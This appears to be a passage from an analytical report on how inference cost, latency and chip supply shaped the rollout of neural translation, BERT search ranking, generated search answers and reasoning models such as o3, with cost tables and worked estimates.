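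The research behind this choice had tested every combination. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trained four models on the same English–French data:

| Encoder | Decoder | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | 40.73 |
| Recurrent | Recurrent | 41.00 |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 41.12 |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 39.92 |

Scores varied by up to 0.2 points during a training run, so the first three models are nearly equal. The recurrent decoder was at least as good as the transformer decoder here, so Google lost no measurable quality by choosing the recurrent one, which was faster at translating. The recurrent model trained more slowly, at 30 examples per second on each GPU compared with 50 for the large transformer, so a laboratory that cared mainly about training speed would have preferred the transformer. Faster translation gave a company that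 had to answer a billion requests a day a reason to keep the recurrent decoder.

The new models raised BLEU by 5 points on average across more than 100 languages, and by 7 for the 50 languages with the least training data. Much of the gain came from other changes, such as cleaner training data and a single large model that learned many languages together. Google changed the transformer's design to fit the latency limit instead of holding it back until it became cheap to run, so a search for serving limits that looked only for delayed launches would have missed the influence of running costs.

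### Fast and Advanced modes

By 2025 Google had a much more capable translator in Gemini, its family of general-purpose language models. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* reported that in November Google began letting users choose between "Fast", for speed and efficiency, and "Advanced", which used Gemini for accuracy. At first, Advanced was available only to some iPhone users and translated only between English and French or Spanish. Engadget tried both modes on a line by the French playwright Molière about a bad poem. Fast produced "fit for the closet" and Advanced, correctly, "fit to be thrown in the toilet". One line proves little about average quality, but translating idioms like this requires understanding context.

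Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, announced Gemini text translation between English and nearly 20 languages on 12 December 2025, on the web and in the apps, for users in the United States and India. Nine months later, Google had announced no wider release for text, but in mid-September 2026 石井 (2026) reported, in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* on the Japanese technology site Jetstream, that the Android app in Japan had begun to offer a choice between "Advanced" and "Classic". The website and the iPhone app there had not changed. Business customers can also choose among a neural translation model of the older kind, a language model specialised for translation, and Gemini, according to Google Cloud's *Translate text*.

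The names of the modes suggest that Gemini is slower or more expensive to run, and we would expect Google to offer a faster mode beside a better one if serving limits mattered. But cost alone probably didn't keep Google from offering Gemini in the rest of the world. If Translate still handled 140 billion words a day, as it did in 2016, it would produce about 5.6 trillion tokens a month. Patil measured a cost of $0.87 per million output tokens for the open-weight model Mixtral under heavy load, and at that rate the monthly bill would be about $5 million. Gemini may cost several times as much, and the estimate leaves out the cost of processing the source text, but Google could afford a bill of that size.

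The pattern of release is also hard to explain by cost alone. 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations* reports that Advanced was the default where it was available, but a company trying to save chips would more naturally make Fast the default. India is also an odd place to start a release meant to limit demand. The quality of Gemini's Japanese doesn't explain the delay in Japan, because users in the United States could already translate between English and Japanese in December 2025. The public evidence doesn't show whether Google was rationing chips by country or testing the new translations in a few markets before replacing a service that people relied on.

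### Live speech translation

Translating speech during a conversation requires much lower latency than translating text. The older method chained three systems, one to transcribe the speech, one to translate the text and one to turn the translation back into speech. *How AI made Meet’s language translation possible* (McHugh-Johnson, 2025) reports that this often took 10 to 20 seconds, too long for natural conversation. The chain also replaced the speaker's voice with a generic one.

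Engineers on Google Meet, Google's video-call service, began work on a replacement translation system in about 2023 and thought it might take five years, but it took two. The new system is a single model that takes in audio and produces translated audio with a delay of two to three seconds. By September 2025 it worked in Italian, Portuguese, German and French.

A faster chip would probably not have made the old chain good enough, because some of the delay came from each system needing output from the one before. Under the thesis, the method itself should change little, but here Google had to replace it. WaveNet was similar in that the fast student model had a different structure from the slow original.

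Part of the remaining delay has little to do with computing. The Meet engineers found that translations arriving in less than two or three seconds were hard to understand. A translator also has to hear enough of a sentence to know what it means. *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, Google's June 2026 announcement of its next model, describes a trade-off between waiting for context and keeping up with the speaker. The model produces speech continuously instead of waiting for the speaker to finish, and Google reports that it stays "just a few seconds behind". That is no shorter than the delay reported for Meet in 2025. The main improvement was in language coverage, which rose from five languages, translated only to and from English, to more than 70 in any combination.

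Google released the model in the Translate apps worldwide at once, and to a few business customers in Meet. Google (2026) announced the wider Meet version, with 63 languages, on 22 October. Each listener chooses a language, and the system detects which language each speaker is using. Everyone in the meeting can use it if the organiser has a suitable paid plan, for up to 90 minutes per meeting on the basic plans and eight hours on the most expensive ones.

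These time limits probably reflect the cost of running the model, since every minute of translated speech takes computation, and a meeting with listeners in several languages presumably needs a separate audio stream for each language. Google may also have set the limits to sell its more expensive plans. The Translate apps offer the same model for listening through headphones, and Google's announcement gave no time limit for that use.

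## Transformer ranking in Bing and Google Search, 2019

Neural networks cost more to use in web search than in translation. A translation service processes each sentence once, but a search engine that ranks pages with a network has to run it on each page it considers before it can show any results. In 2019 Microsoft's Bing, and then Google Search, began ranking results with versions of BERT, a language model that Google researchers had published in October 2018.

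### What BERT adds to ranking

BERT is an encoder-only transformer, so it processes text but does not generate it. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They hid some of the tokens, and the network learned to predict them from the text on both sides. It also learned to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Neither task needs human labels. The published models had 12 layers and 110 million parameters, or 24 layers and 340 million.

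To adapt BERT to ranking, a developer joins the query and a passage from a web page into one input. The last layer produces a list of numbers, h, that summarises the pair, and one added layer converts it into probabilities:

P(relevant), P(irrelevant) = softmax(W × h).

Softmax also turns attention scores into attention weights. The developer trains the weights W and adjusts the rest of the network on pairs that people have labelled relevant or irrelevant.

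Attention connects every word of the query with every word of the passage, so word order and small words can change the score. Google's launch announcement, *Understanding searches better than ever before*, gives the example query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system did not properly account for "to" and returned pages for US citizens travelling to Brazil. With BERT, Google could return a page for Brazilians travelling to the United States.

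### The cost of scoring many pages

Search engines limit the cost by ranking in stages. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, described the stages under oath in an antitrust case, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records. As many as ten million pages may match a query. Cheap methods cut these to several hundred, and only then do most of the neural networks adjust the order. RankBrain, a simpler network that Google introduced in 2015, scored only the top 20 or 30 pages because it was too expensive to run on hundreds. The load on the final stage is

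inferences per second = searches per second × passages scored per search.

A billion searches a day is about 11,600 a second on average, so scoring 30 passages for each takes about 350,000 inferences a second.

Each inference produces a single score instead of generating text token by token, and different machines can score different passages at the same time. The latency limit therefore applies to one inference or batch, while the cost depends on the total number of inferences. Search companies watch latency closely. In 2017, Google employees found that Bing returned results on phones about 300 milliseconds faster than Google did, and Google set a goal of cutting its average latency by the same amount.

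The time available for a neural network is much shorter than that. *Model Compression with Multi-Task Knowledge Distillation for Web-scale Question Answering System* (Yang, Shou and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, gave a limit of about 10 milliseconds for a commercial system that finds passages to answer users' questions. On one GPU, the 12-layer BERT scored 52 question–passage pairs a second when it took them one at a time, or about 19 milliseconds each. The 24-layer model scored 16 a second.

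The limit applied only to rare questions, because the system computed the answers to common ones in advance and looked them up. A later paper, *Model Compression with Two-stage Multi-teacher Knowledge Distillation for Web Question Answering System* (Yang, Shou and colleagues, 2019), put this advance work at around 10 billion pairs and the speed of the 12-layer model at 624 pairs a second. At that speed, the job would take one GPU about 185 days, or 185 GPUs one day. A large company could afford that, so the full model was too slow mainly for questions the system had not seen before.

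### Microsoft's figures

Bing's engineers first distilled a larger model into one with three layers, but even this was expensive to run. Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* (2019) reports four tests. In the table, the inferences per second are the batch size divided by the time, and the last column is the number of seconds a million inferences would take at that rate.

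| Hardware and software | Batch size | Time per batch | Inferences per second | Machines for a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 CPU cores | 1 | 77 ms | 13 | 77,000 |
| Older GPU, standard software | 1 | 20 ms | 50 | 20,000 |
| Older GPU, rewritten software | 4 | 9 ms | 444 | 2,250 |
| Newer GPU, rewritten software, lower precision | 64 | 6 ms | 10,667 | 94 |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's statement that running a single search improvement on CPUs would have required tens of thousands of servers. The value in the last row is about 820 times that in the first, close to the 800-fold gain Microsoft advertised.

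On the machines Bing actually used, the gain over the CPU test was closer to 40-fold than 800-fold. Microsoft reported that more than 2,000 GPU machines in four regions served over a million inferences a second, or about 500 per machine, a twentieth of the best test result. Microsoft did not explain the difference in its 2019 announcement, but Bing disclosed in 2021 that the original model had run on the older GPUs, which explains most of it. Those GPUs had run 444 inferences a second in the test, so an average of 500 is about what we would expect.

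Bing's average was slightly above the test result, but it should have been below it, because a real service needs spare capacity for busy periods. This may be because some of Bing's machines were newer or had more than one GPU, or because the total was well above 2,000. Microsoft also did not explain why it kept the older GPUs, which it had first chosen because they cost less and were available in more regions. Availability is the more plausible reason for keeping them, since the newer machine was 24 times as fast and is unlikely to have cost 24 times as much. If so, both chip supply and cost constrained the launch.

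The CPU test also understates how fast BERT could run on CPUs. In January 2020 Ning, Yan and colleagues reported in *Microsoft open sources breakthrough optimizations for transformer inference on GPU and CPU* that better software ran a three-layer BERT about 100 times a second on a CPU and about 10,000 times a second on a GPU. At that CPU speed, a million inferences a second would take about 10,000 CPU servers instead of 77,000. Bing may already have had faster CPU software in 2019. In August 2019 Rangan Majumder, a manager at Bing, said GPUs had raised throughput only fivefold, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). If Majumder was comparing CPUs with the older GPUs at 444 inferences a second, the CPU system handled about 90.

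Ten thousand servers would still have been a large expense for one improvement to a free product, but perhaps one Microsoft could afford. The company was also advertising the GPU machines it rents to customers, so it had a reason to compare them with a slow alternative.

### What the smaller model gave up

Yang and colleagues trained their three-layer model on two kinds of target. One was a human label for each pair, and the other was the scores of several 12-layer teachers:

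training error = (1 − α) × error against the human label + α × average of (teacher's score − student's score)².

A human label is only 0 or 1, but a teacher's score of 0.6 also tells the student that the case is close. The best results came with α = 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the teachers. The researchers then varied the number of layers and measured how often each model correctly judged whether a passage answered the question:

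| Model | Pairs per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, 12 layers | 52 | 80.9% |
| Student, 9 layers | 66 | 80.6% |
| Student, 5 layers | 141 | 78.5% |
| Student, 3 layers | 217 | 77.2% |
| Student, 1 layer | 511 | 70.0% |

The three-layer model was four times as fast as the original and made about a fifth more errors. A one-layer model lost another seven points, which helps to explain why the researchers stopped at three.

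Training the student on about 100 million unlabelled pairs scored by the teachers recovered part of the loss, raising its accuracy to 78.5%. On a larger set of labelled data, the student beat the original, with 79.2% against 77.0%. But the student had several teachers and far more examples than the original model. A larger student with the same training would probably have done better still, so this result doesn't show that removing nine layers had no effect on accuracy.

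Ning and colleagues stated that distillation caused no "significant loss in accuracy" in the model that ranked Bing's results, but they gave no figures, and there is no other public evidence. Results for the question-answering model, the closest available comparison, suggest a loss of a few percentage points at most.

Outside Microsoft, *Understanding BERT Rankers Under Distillation* (2020) also reports that distilled models can rank about as well as the original and run much faster, although the smallest ones needed more data and longer training. Even small transformers were too slow for some companies. *BERT2DNN* (2020), a paper on search in online shops, estimates that distilled transformers with three to six layers took 10 to 100 seconds to score 12,800 examples, or 128 to 1,280 a second. The paper therefore uses a distilled model that is not a transformer.

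Bing's users, however, went straight from the older ranking system to the three-layer model, without ever having had the 12-layer one. Microsoft called this change its largest quality improvement of the past year.

### Google's launch

Google announced its own use of BERT on 25 October 2019, starting with English searches in the United States (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*). Google said BERT would improve its understanding of one in ten of these searches. It also applied BERT to featured snippets, the short answers above the results, in about two dozen countries. Nayak called the change the biggest in five years. Google admitted errors remained. For the search "what state is south of Nebraska", BERT's best guess was a community called South Nebraska.

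In the announcement, Google said that some BERT models pushed the limits of traditional hardware, so it was using its latest Cloud TPUs to serve search results for the first time. Google had already named search ranking as a use of its first TPU in 2016, so "for the first time" presumably referred to the newer chip, which VentureBeat (2020) identified as the third generation.

Google did not publish its model's speed or size, or the number of chips it used, so outsiders cannot repeat the Bing calculation for Google or tell how much quality Google gave up. The figure of one in ten is also ambiguous. Google may have run BERT on only a tenth of searches to save chips, or run it on all of them and found that it improved the results for a tenth. Bing was applying its models to every Bing query worldwide by November 2019.

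### Cost, control and timing

Bing began using BERT-style models in April 2019, six months after the BERT paper and six months before Google's announcement, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing says it has been applying BERT since April*. The lag between paper and deployment was much shorter than the two years between the first neural translation papers and Google's launch. Serving limits do not seem to have delayed BERT for long. They mainly limited the size of the model that users received, since Microsoft considered a 12- or 24-layer model too expensive to run for every query.

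Microsoft's account doesn't show whether the cost fell before or after the launch. It dates the launch to April but gives no dates for the GPU tests. By August, Majumder was crediting GPUs with having "further optimized" the model, which could mean the first version ran on other hardware.

Google's extra six months are harder to explain. Google had invented BERT and had its own chips, so a lack of knowledge or hardware is not an obvious reason. It had more searches to serve, and it reported testing extensively before the launch. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google weighs quality against capacity, latency and complexity when deciding on a launch. He said it thinks more in terms of a fixed capacity than of cost, and that constraint is close to the chip limit.

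Google had reasons besides cost to limit the role of neural networks in ranking. According to a 2019 Google presentation, the company was not turning ranking over to deep learning entirely, partly because deep learning was "still a black box" and partly because it did not scale as well as older methods. Nayak agreed that handing over everything would be risky and hard to control. Google also got better results by combining BERT's signals with traditional ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google would probably have kept much of its older system even if computation had been free.

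### Larger models after 2019

By 2021, Bing had used later savings to run models with many more layers on longer passages, and it was serving tens of millions of inferences a second on thousands of machines with newer GPUs. In a test of a six-layer model, its engineers raised throughput on one GPU from 1,123 to 3,174 inferences a second by merging operations, using 8-bit quantization and running two streams of requests at once. Bing wrote that the models would have been impossible to ship without these improvements.

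Google continued to train small models from large ones with its later model MUM. Nayak testified that MUM was "too big and too slow" to run on every query, according to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, so Google served the simpler models trained from it.

By 2024, BERT was small compared with newer language models. *Best Practices for Distilling Large Language Models into BERT for Web Search* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter ranking model that took about 100 milliseconds, too long for a search engine. The researchers distilled it into a 12-layer BERT that took about 20 milliseconds and a six-layer one that took about 10.

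## Generated answers in web search, 2023 to 2026

Google and Bing used BERT to choose and order web pages, which the user still had to read. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, search companies had to decide whether a language model should read the pages and write the answer. This takes much more computation than ranking, because a language model runs once for every token it writes and is usually far larger than a ranking model. To base the answer on current pages, the search engine also has to run an ordinary search first.

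### The 2023 estimates

In February 2023, Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023) quoted John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. The Japan Times (2023), which carried the same report, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ChatGPT's computing costs "eye-watering" and put them at a couple of cents or more per conversation. Slashdot quoted the report's estimate of several billion dollars in total extra costs.

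Altman knew his own company's bills, but Hennessy gave only a rough ratio. Turning a unit cost into a yearly bill takes two more inputs:

extra cost per year = searches per year × share that get a generated answer × extra cost of each answer.

Suppose a generated answer cost 2 cents. This is probably too high, since Altman's figure was for a whole conversation. An ordinary search would then cost 0.2 cents by Hennessy's ratio, so each generated answer would add 1.8 cents. A billion generated answers a day would cost an extra $6.6 billion a year, in line with the "several billion" in the report. But Google handled several billion searches a day, so answering all of them this way would have cost tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with its annual net income of about $60 billion.

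The result therefore depended heavily on the share of searches that got an answer, which Google could choose. It also depended on how long the unit cost would stay at its 2023 level. Dean's 2013 projection for speech recognition had assumed a fixed unit cost and proved too pessimistic. Hennessy, by contrast, expected fine-tuning to reduce the expense quickly, according to VOA.

### Google's rollout and its disclosed costs

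Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing in early February 2023. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google would bring language models to Search but gave no date (Fortune, 2023). In May, Google opened an experiment called the Search Generative Experience (SGE) to users who signed up through Search Labs, its programme for testing new features. SGE placed a generated summary above the ordinary results.

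Google first disclosed the change in cost on its April 2024 earnings call, when it said that machine costs for SGE responses had fallen 80% since the Labs launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google SGE AI Answers Now Cost 80% Less To Generate* (2024). In May 2024 it launched the feature for all users in the United States as AI Overviews. In 2025 it added AI Mode, a conversational form of search that allows follow-up questions. By October 2025 AI Mode was available in 40 languages and had over 75 million daily users, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

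Google has since disclosed three more reductions, one from autumn 2024 (Search Engine Journal, *Google Q3 Report*) and two from 2026 (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call* and *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

| Date of disclosure | What Google reported | Starting point | Monthly users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Machine cost of SGE responses down 80% | Launch in Labs, May 2023 | Volunteers only |
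| October 2024 | Cost of AI Overview queries down 90%, while the Gemini model doubled in size | 18 months earlier | Over 1 billion (AI Overviews) |
| April 2026 | Cost of "core AI responses" down more than 30% | The move to Gemini 3 | Not given |
| July 2026 | Cost of AI Mode responses at its lowest level | Launch of AI Mode, 2025 | Over 1 billion (AI Mode) |

The first two figures seem to share a starting point, since the experiment began about 18 months before October 2024. If so, an answer that cost 100 units in spring 2023 cost 20 in April 2024 and 10 in October 2024, which means the cost halved roughly every five or six months both before and after the wide launch.

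A fall of that size makes a large difference to whether a company can afford a free feature. Google's search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). About 1.7 billion generated answers a day would cost 5% of that revenue at 2 cents each and 0.5% at 0.2 cents each.

### Limits of the disclosed figures

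Google gave percentages without the underlying amounts, so nobody outside the company can convert them into cents. The 0.2 cents above assumes that the 90% fall began from the 2-cent estimate for ChatGPT, but SGE was a different product and ran on Google's own models and chips. Google also chose what to disclose and when, and it was addressing investors who were worried about this cost.

The product also changed between measurements. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, and longer questions may well bring longer answers, which cost more to generate. If answers were getting longer, efficiency improved more than the fall in cost per answer suggests. If Google made them shorter, part of the saving came from giving users less text.

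Google said it cut costs by 90% while doubling the size of the model. That would equal a 95% cut for a model of constant size only if cost rose in proportion to size. A mixture-of-experts model can double in size with a much smaller increase in computation, and Google did not say what it meant by size.

Some of the early saving may have come from higher use. Patil's test of Mixtral found that the cost per token on the same chips was about 17 times higher at one request per second than at 25. An experiment open only to volunteers may have run on underused machines, in which case more users would have lowered the cost per answer without any technical advance. Google credited hardware, engineering and "technical breakthroughs" but did not say how much each contributed. But it could have filled spare capacity with other work from the start, which would make the effect of higher use small.

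The figure of more than 30% is the hardest to interpret because Google did not say whether it was comparing with the cost just before the move to Gemini 3 or just after it. If the new model at first raised the cost of an answer by half, a 30% fall from that peak would leave the cost 5% above its old level. AI Mode launched before Gemini 3 came out, so if its responses cost less in July 2026 than at any time since launch, as the July statement said, Google had reversed any increase that the new model caused. The statement does not give the size of the fall, which could be 1% or 90%.

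All four figures are also for single answers. Google's cost per answer fell by 90% over 18 months, but the audience for its generated answers grew from a group of volunteers to more than a billion users in the same period, so its total bill for them almost certainly rose.

Pichai also said in April 2026 that Google had cut the latency of Search by more than 35% in five years while adding AI features. He did not say whether the figure includes the time to finish a generated answer or only the time until the results page appears. For users who read the ordinary results while the summary loads, only the second matters.

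### Which searches get an answer, and from which model

Google can also spend less by generating fewer answers or using smaller models. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a person who had worked on Google's search told The Information that the company tried models of different sizes for different types of query. The person also said that Google showed a generated answer only when it expected one to be better than ordinary results.

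The savings from the two methods compound. In the earlier routing example, sending 80% of requests to a small model cut the average cost to 28% of the large model's. If Google also generated an answer for only one search in five, the total would fall to 5.6% of the cost of answering every search with the large model. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company could cut its bill by 94% without better chips or models.

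Only the first method lowers the cost per response, which is the figure Google reports. Showing fewer answers reduces the total bill but could raise the reported average if the searches left out are the easy ones. Leaving out a summary saves money, but it also improves the page for somebody who types the name of a website and does not need one. The rule about when to show an answer is therefore weak evidence that Google was rationing computation.

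The choice of model is better evidence. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a much more capable model, in October 2026, but consumers can use it in AI Mode and the Gemini app only with a paid plan (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Four days earlier, Google had limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, removing access to the larger Flash and Pro models. Google gave no reason for the change, but fear of errors is an unlikely one, since free users now get a weaker model and paying for a plan does not show that a user is careful.

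A shortage of chips is more plausible. On the 28 October earnings call, Pichai said developers had taken up Argon quickly even though Google was short of computing power for it, according to NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. He said more efficient models would follow soon, both for developers who wanted to save time and money and for use by billions of people. Google had taken the same approach with its earlier language model MUM.

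Google is partly responsible for the shortage because it rents its chips to other companies. Its cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and in October 2025 Alphabet mentioned Anthropic's plan to use up to a million TPUs. While customers are waiting for chips, the real cost of a free search answer is the rent Google could have earned on the chips that generate it. That rent may be well above what Google spends on the hardware and electricity.

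### Errors and reputation

In 2023 Google had reason to worry about accuracy as well as cost. Its chatbot, Bard, made factual errors in its first public demonstration, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to the public only after Microsoft had launched its chatbot in Bing. Search users expect correct answers, and a generated summary at the top of the page appears to come from Google itself, whereas errors on a linked page are the website's fault.

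Concern for reputation explains Google's hesitation before February 2023 better than cost does. If cost had been the obstacle, we would expect the company with the cheapest computing to launch first. Google had been building its own inference chips for almost a decade, but OpenAI released a free chatbot first, despite costs its chief executive called eye-watering. OpenAI was a small company with no search business to damage.

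Accuracy is a weaker explanation for the wide launch in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing absurd AI Overviews, including one that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Google kept the feature and tightened the rules for which searches trigger it. The company evidently launched before solving the problem of errors, although after a year of testing it may have believed they were rare enough. The later rise to a billion monthly users suggests that the errors did not drive people away.

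### Advertising revenue

Google earns most of its search revenue from advertisements beside the results, and a user satisfied by a generated answer may have less reason to click on them. Generated answers therefore risked reducing Google's revenue from each search as well as raising its cost.

Google reported in October 2026 that AI Mode earns less. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second, although queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, cited lower income from AI Mode, currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending as causes, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Google did not disclose how much less AI Mode earns. Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) judges all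 but one of Google's reasons to be temporary.

Schindler also said that most AI Mode queries are additional searches that users would not otherwise have made. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation of the slowdown, because an additional query adds to revenue even if it earns very little. AI Mode could have slowed growth only if some of its queries replaced ordinary searches that would have earned more. If the rough estimate of 0.2 cents is anywhere near correct, the extent of this replacement matters far more to Google than the cost of writing the answers.

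However, fear of losing advertising revenue did not make Google delay the release until generated answers earned as much as ordinary results. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) reports that Google expanded AI Mode to more than a billion users before it began showing advertisements in it outside the United States. Pichai describes this order as deliberate, with the product first, "followed by monetization", and compares it to Google's move to mobile phones.

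### Competition and the order of events

Competition best explains why Google began when it did. It opened its experiment in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release and three months after Microsoft's launch. The cost per answer was at its highest, but users now had alternatives to Google. Competition can also explain why Google later accepted lower revenue per query, since a search that moves to ChatGPT earns Google nothing.

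Falling costs could explain the next step, the expansion from volunteers to the whole United States. In the earlier example, a billion answers a day cost an extra $6.6 billion a year. If all of that went to renting chips at $2 per chip-hour, it would keep about 375,000 chips busy around the clock, and Google would have had to find them while every other AI company was also buying. An 80% cut reduces the cost to $1.3 billion and the number of chips to 75,000. Google could perhaps have paid the original $6.6 billion, about a tenth of its yearly profit, but it would have struggled to find the chips quickly. It offered the feature on a small scale while it was expensive and widely once it was cheaper, which fits the thesis.

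A year of quality testing would have produced the same sequence, though, and Google had good reason to test after Bard's errors. The 80% fall also came from work Google did because it wanted to launch. Pichai said on the April 2024 call that Google was "very, very confident" it could manage the cost of serving these queries. This suggests that cost was no longer the main concern by then, but it doesn't show when that changed.

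The evidence that serving limits affected the choice of model is therefore stronger than the evidence that they affected the launch date. By October 2026 Google had a billion people using AI Mode, years of experience with errors and a clear reason to compete with ChatGPT, but it offered Gemini 4 Argon in AI Mode only to paying users.

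## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

With test-time compute, a provider can get a better answer by using more tokens on a question, either for longer reasoning or for more attempts. The number of tokens can vary more than a thousandfold on a single question. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one visual puzzle, the standard version of Google's Gemini 3 used 96 reasoning tokens and the slower Deep Think version used 138,000.

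### How more computation buys accuracy

The idea dates from 2022, when Google researchers published two ways of getting better answers from a model without retraining it. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model worked examples, and the model writes out its working before it answers. The model can read each step when it writes the next one, so it can solve a problem in small pieces. In self-consistency, a program runs the same question several times with some randomness, ignores the working and takes the most common final answer.

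A vote helps if the model is right more often than it gives any particular wrong answer. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that all the wrong attempts agree with each other. The chance that most of n attempts are right is then

P = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If p is 0.6, five attempts raise the chance of a right answer to 68% and 25 attempts raise it to 85%. If p is 0.4, 25 attempts lower it to 15%. Wrong answers usually differ from each other in practice, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes.

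Selection works better than voting when somebody can check an answer cheaply, for example by running a program against its tests. One right attempt is then enough, and the chance of getting at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If attempts were independent, a model that is right 10% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts. Real gains are smaller because a model that misreads a question once tends to misread it again. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the gains often level off after a few factors of ten.

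In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. OpenAI's chart showed that 100 times more computation per question raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. These readings are rough because the chart's horizontal axis has no numbers, but they explain why a company would spend heavily on each answer.

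### o3 on the ARC puzzles

The best-documented case is o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a benchmark Chollet devised in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024.

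ARC Prize, the nonprofit organisation that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 on 100 puzzles that it had not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs that ARC Prize has since revised:

| | Cheaper setting | Dearer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
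| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The more expensive run used 172 times as much computation as the other, according to ARC Prize. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. It cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half, solving about 12 more at an additional total cost of about $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI has not explained how it chose one answer from 1,024 attempts, but ARC Prize guessed that a second model evaluated the reasoning.

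The waiting time rose much less than the cost because many attempts can run at once. It still rose tenfold, perhaps because the slowest of 1,024 attempts takes much longer than the slowest of six, or because OpenAI did not have enough free chips to run them all at once. A user might wait 14 minutes for an answer to an important question.

Getting enough chips would be a bigger problem. Answering a million such questions a day would take 57 trillion tokens, 114 times the daily output of the service in the earlier worked example, which answered a billion requests a day.

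### Why the cost estimates differ tenfold

ARC Prize knew how many tokens o3 had used but not what they cost, because OpenAI had never sold this model. It therefore borrowed the price of another OpenAI model and changed its choice twice:

| Date of estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize used | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, dearer setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | about $60 | about $3,400 |
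| March 2025 | o1-pro | about $600 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $4,560 |

The token count is 57 million in every row. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the first increase, which came from the price change alone. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, had reached a similar figure to the first row by multiplying the $6,677 cost of the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles by 172, which gives about $2,900 a puzzle. ARC Prize's table still lists the cheaper setting at $167 for each public puzzle, a figure left over from March 2025 and based on o1-pro pricing. At $80 per million tokens, it would be about $22.

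The o3-pro price is the most reasonable to use because o3-pro is a closely related model that OpenAI sold. But a price includes the seller's margin, and the preview may have cost more per token to run than the model OpenAI later released. By June 2025 OpenAI was selling the ordinary o3 for $8 per million output tokens, which would put the more expensive setting at about $460 a puzzle. Every estimate is therefore at least 90 times what ARC Prize paid a person per puzzle.

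### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% and 87.5% for the preview. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and most of the others failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right, but they were probably the easier puzzles, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

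OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and did not offer the same level of test-time compute. The released model was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Two other differences were unrelated to running costs. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not trained the released model directly on them, and it had tuned the released model for conversation. The results don't show how much of the drop came from each change.

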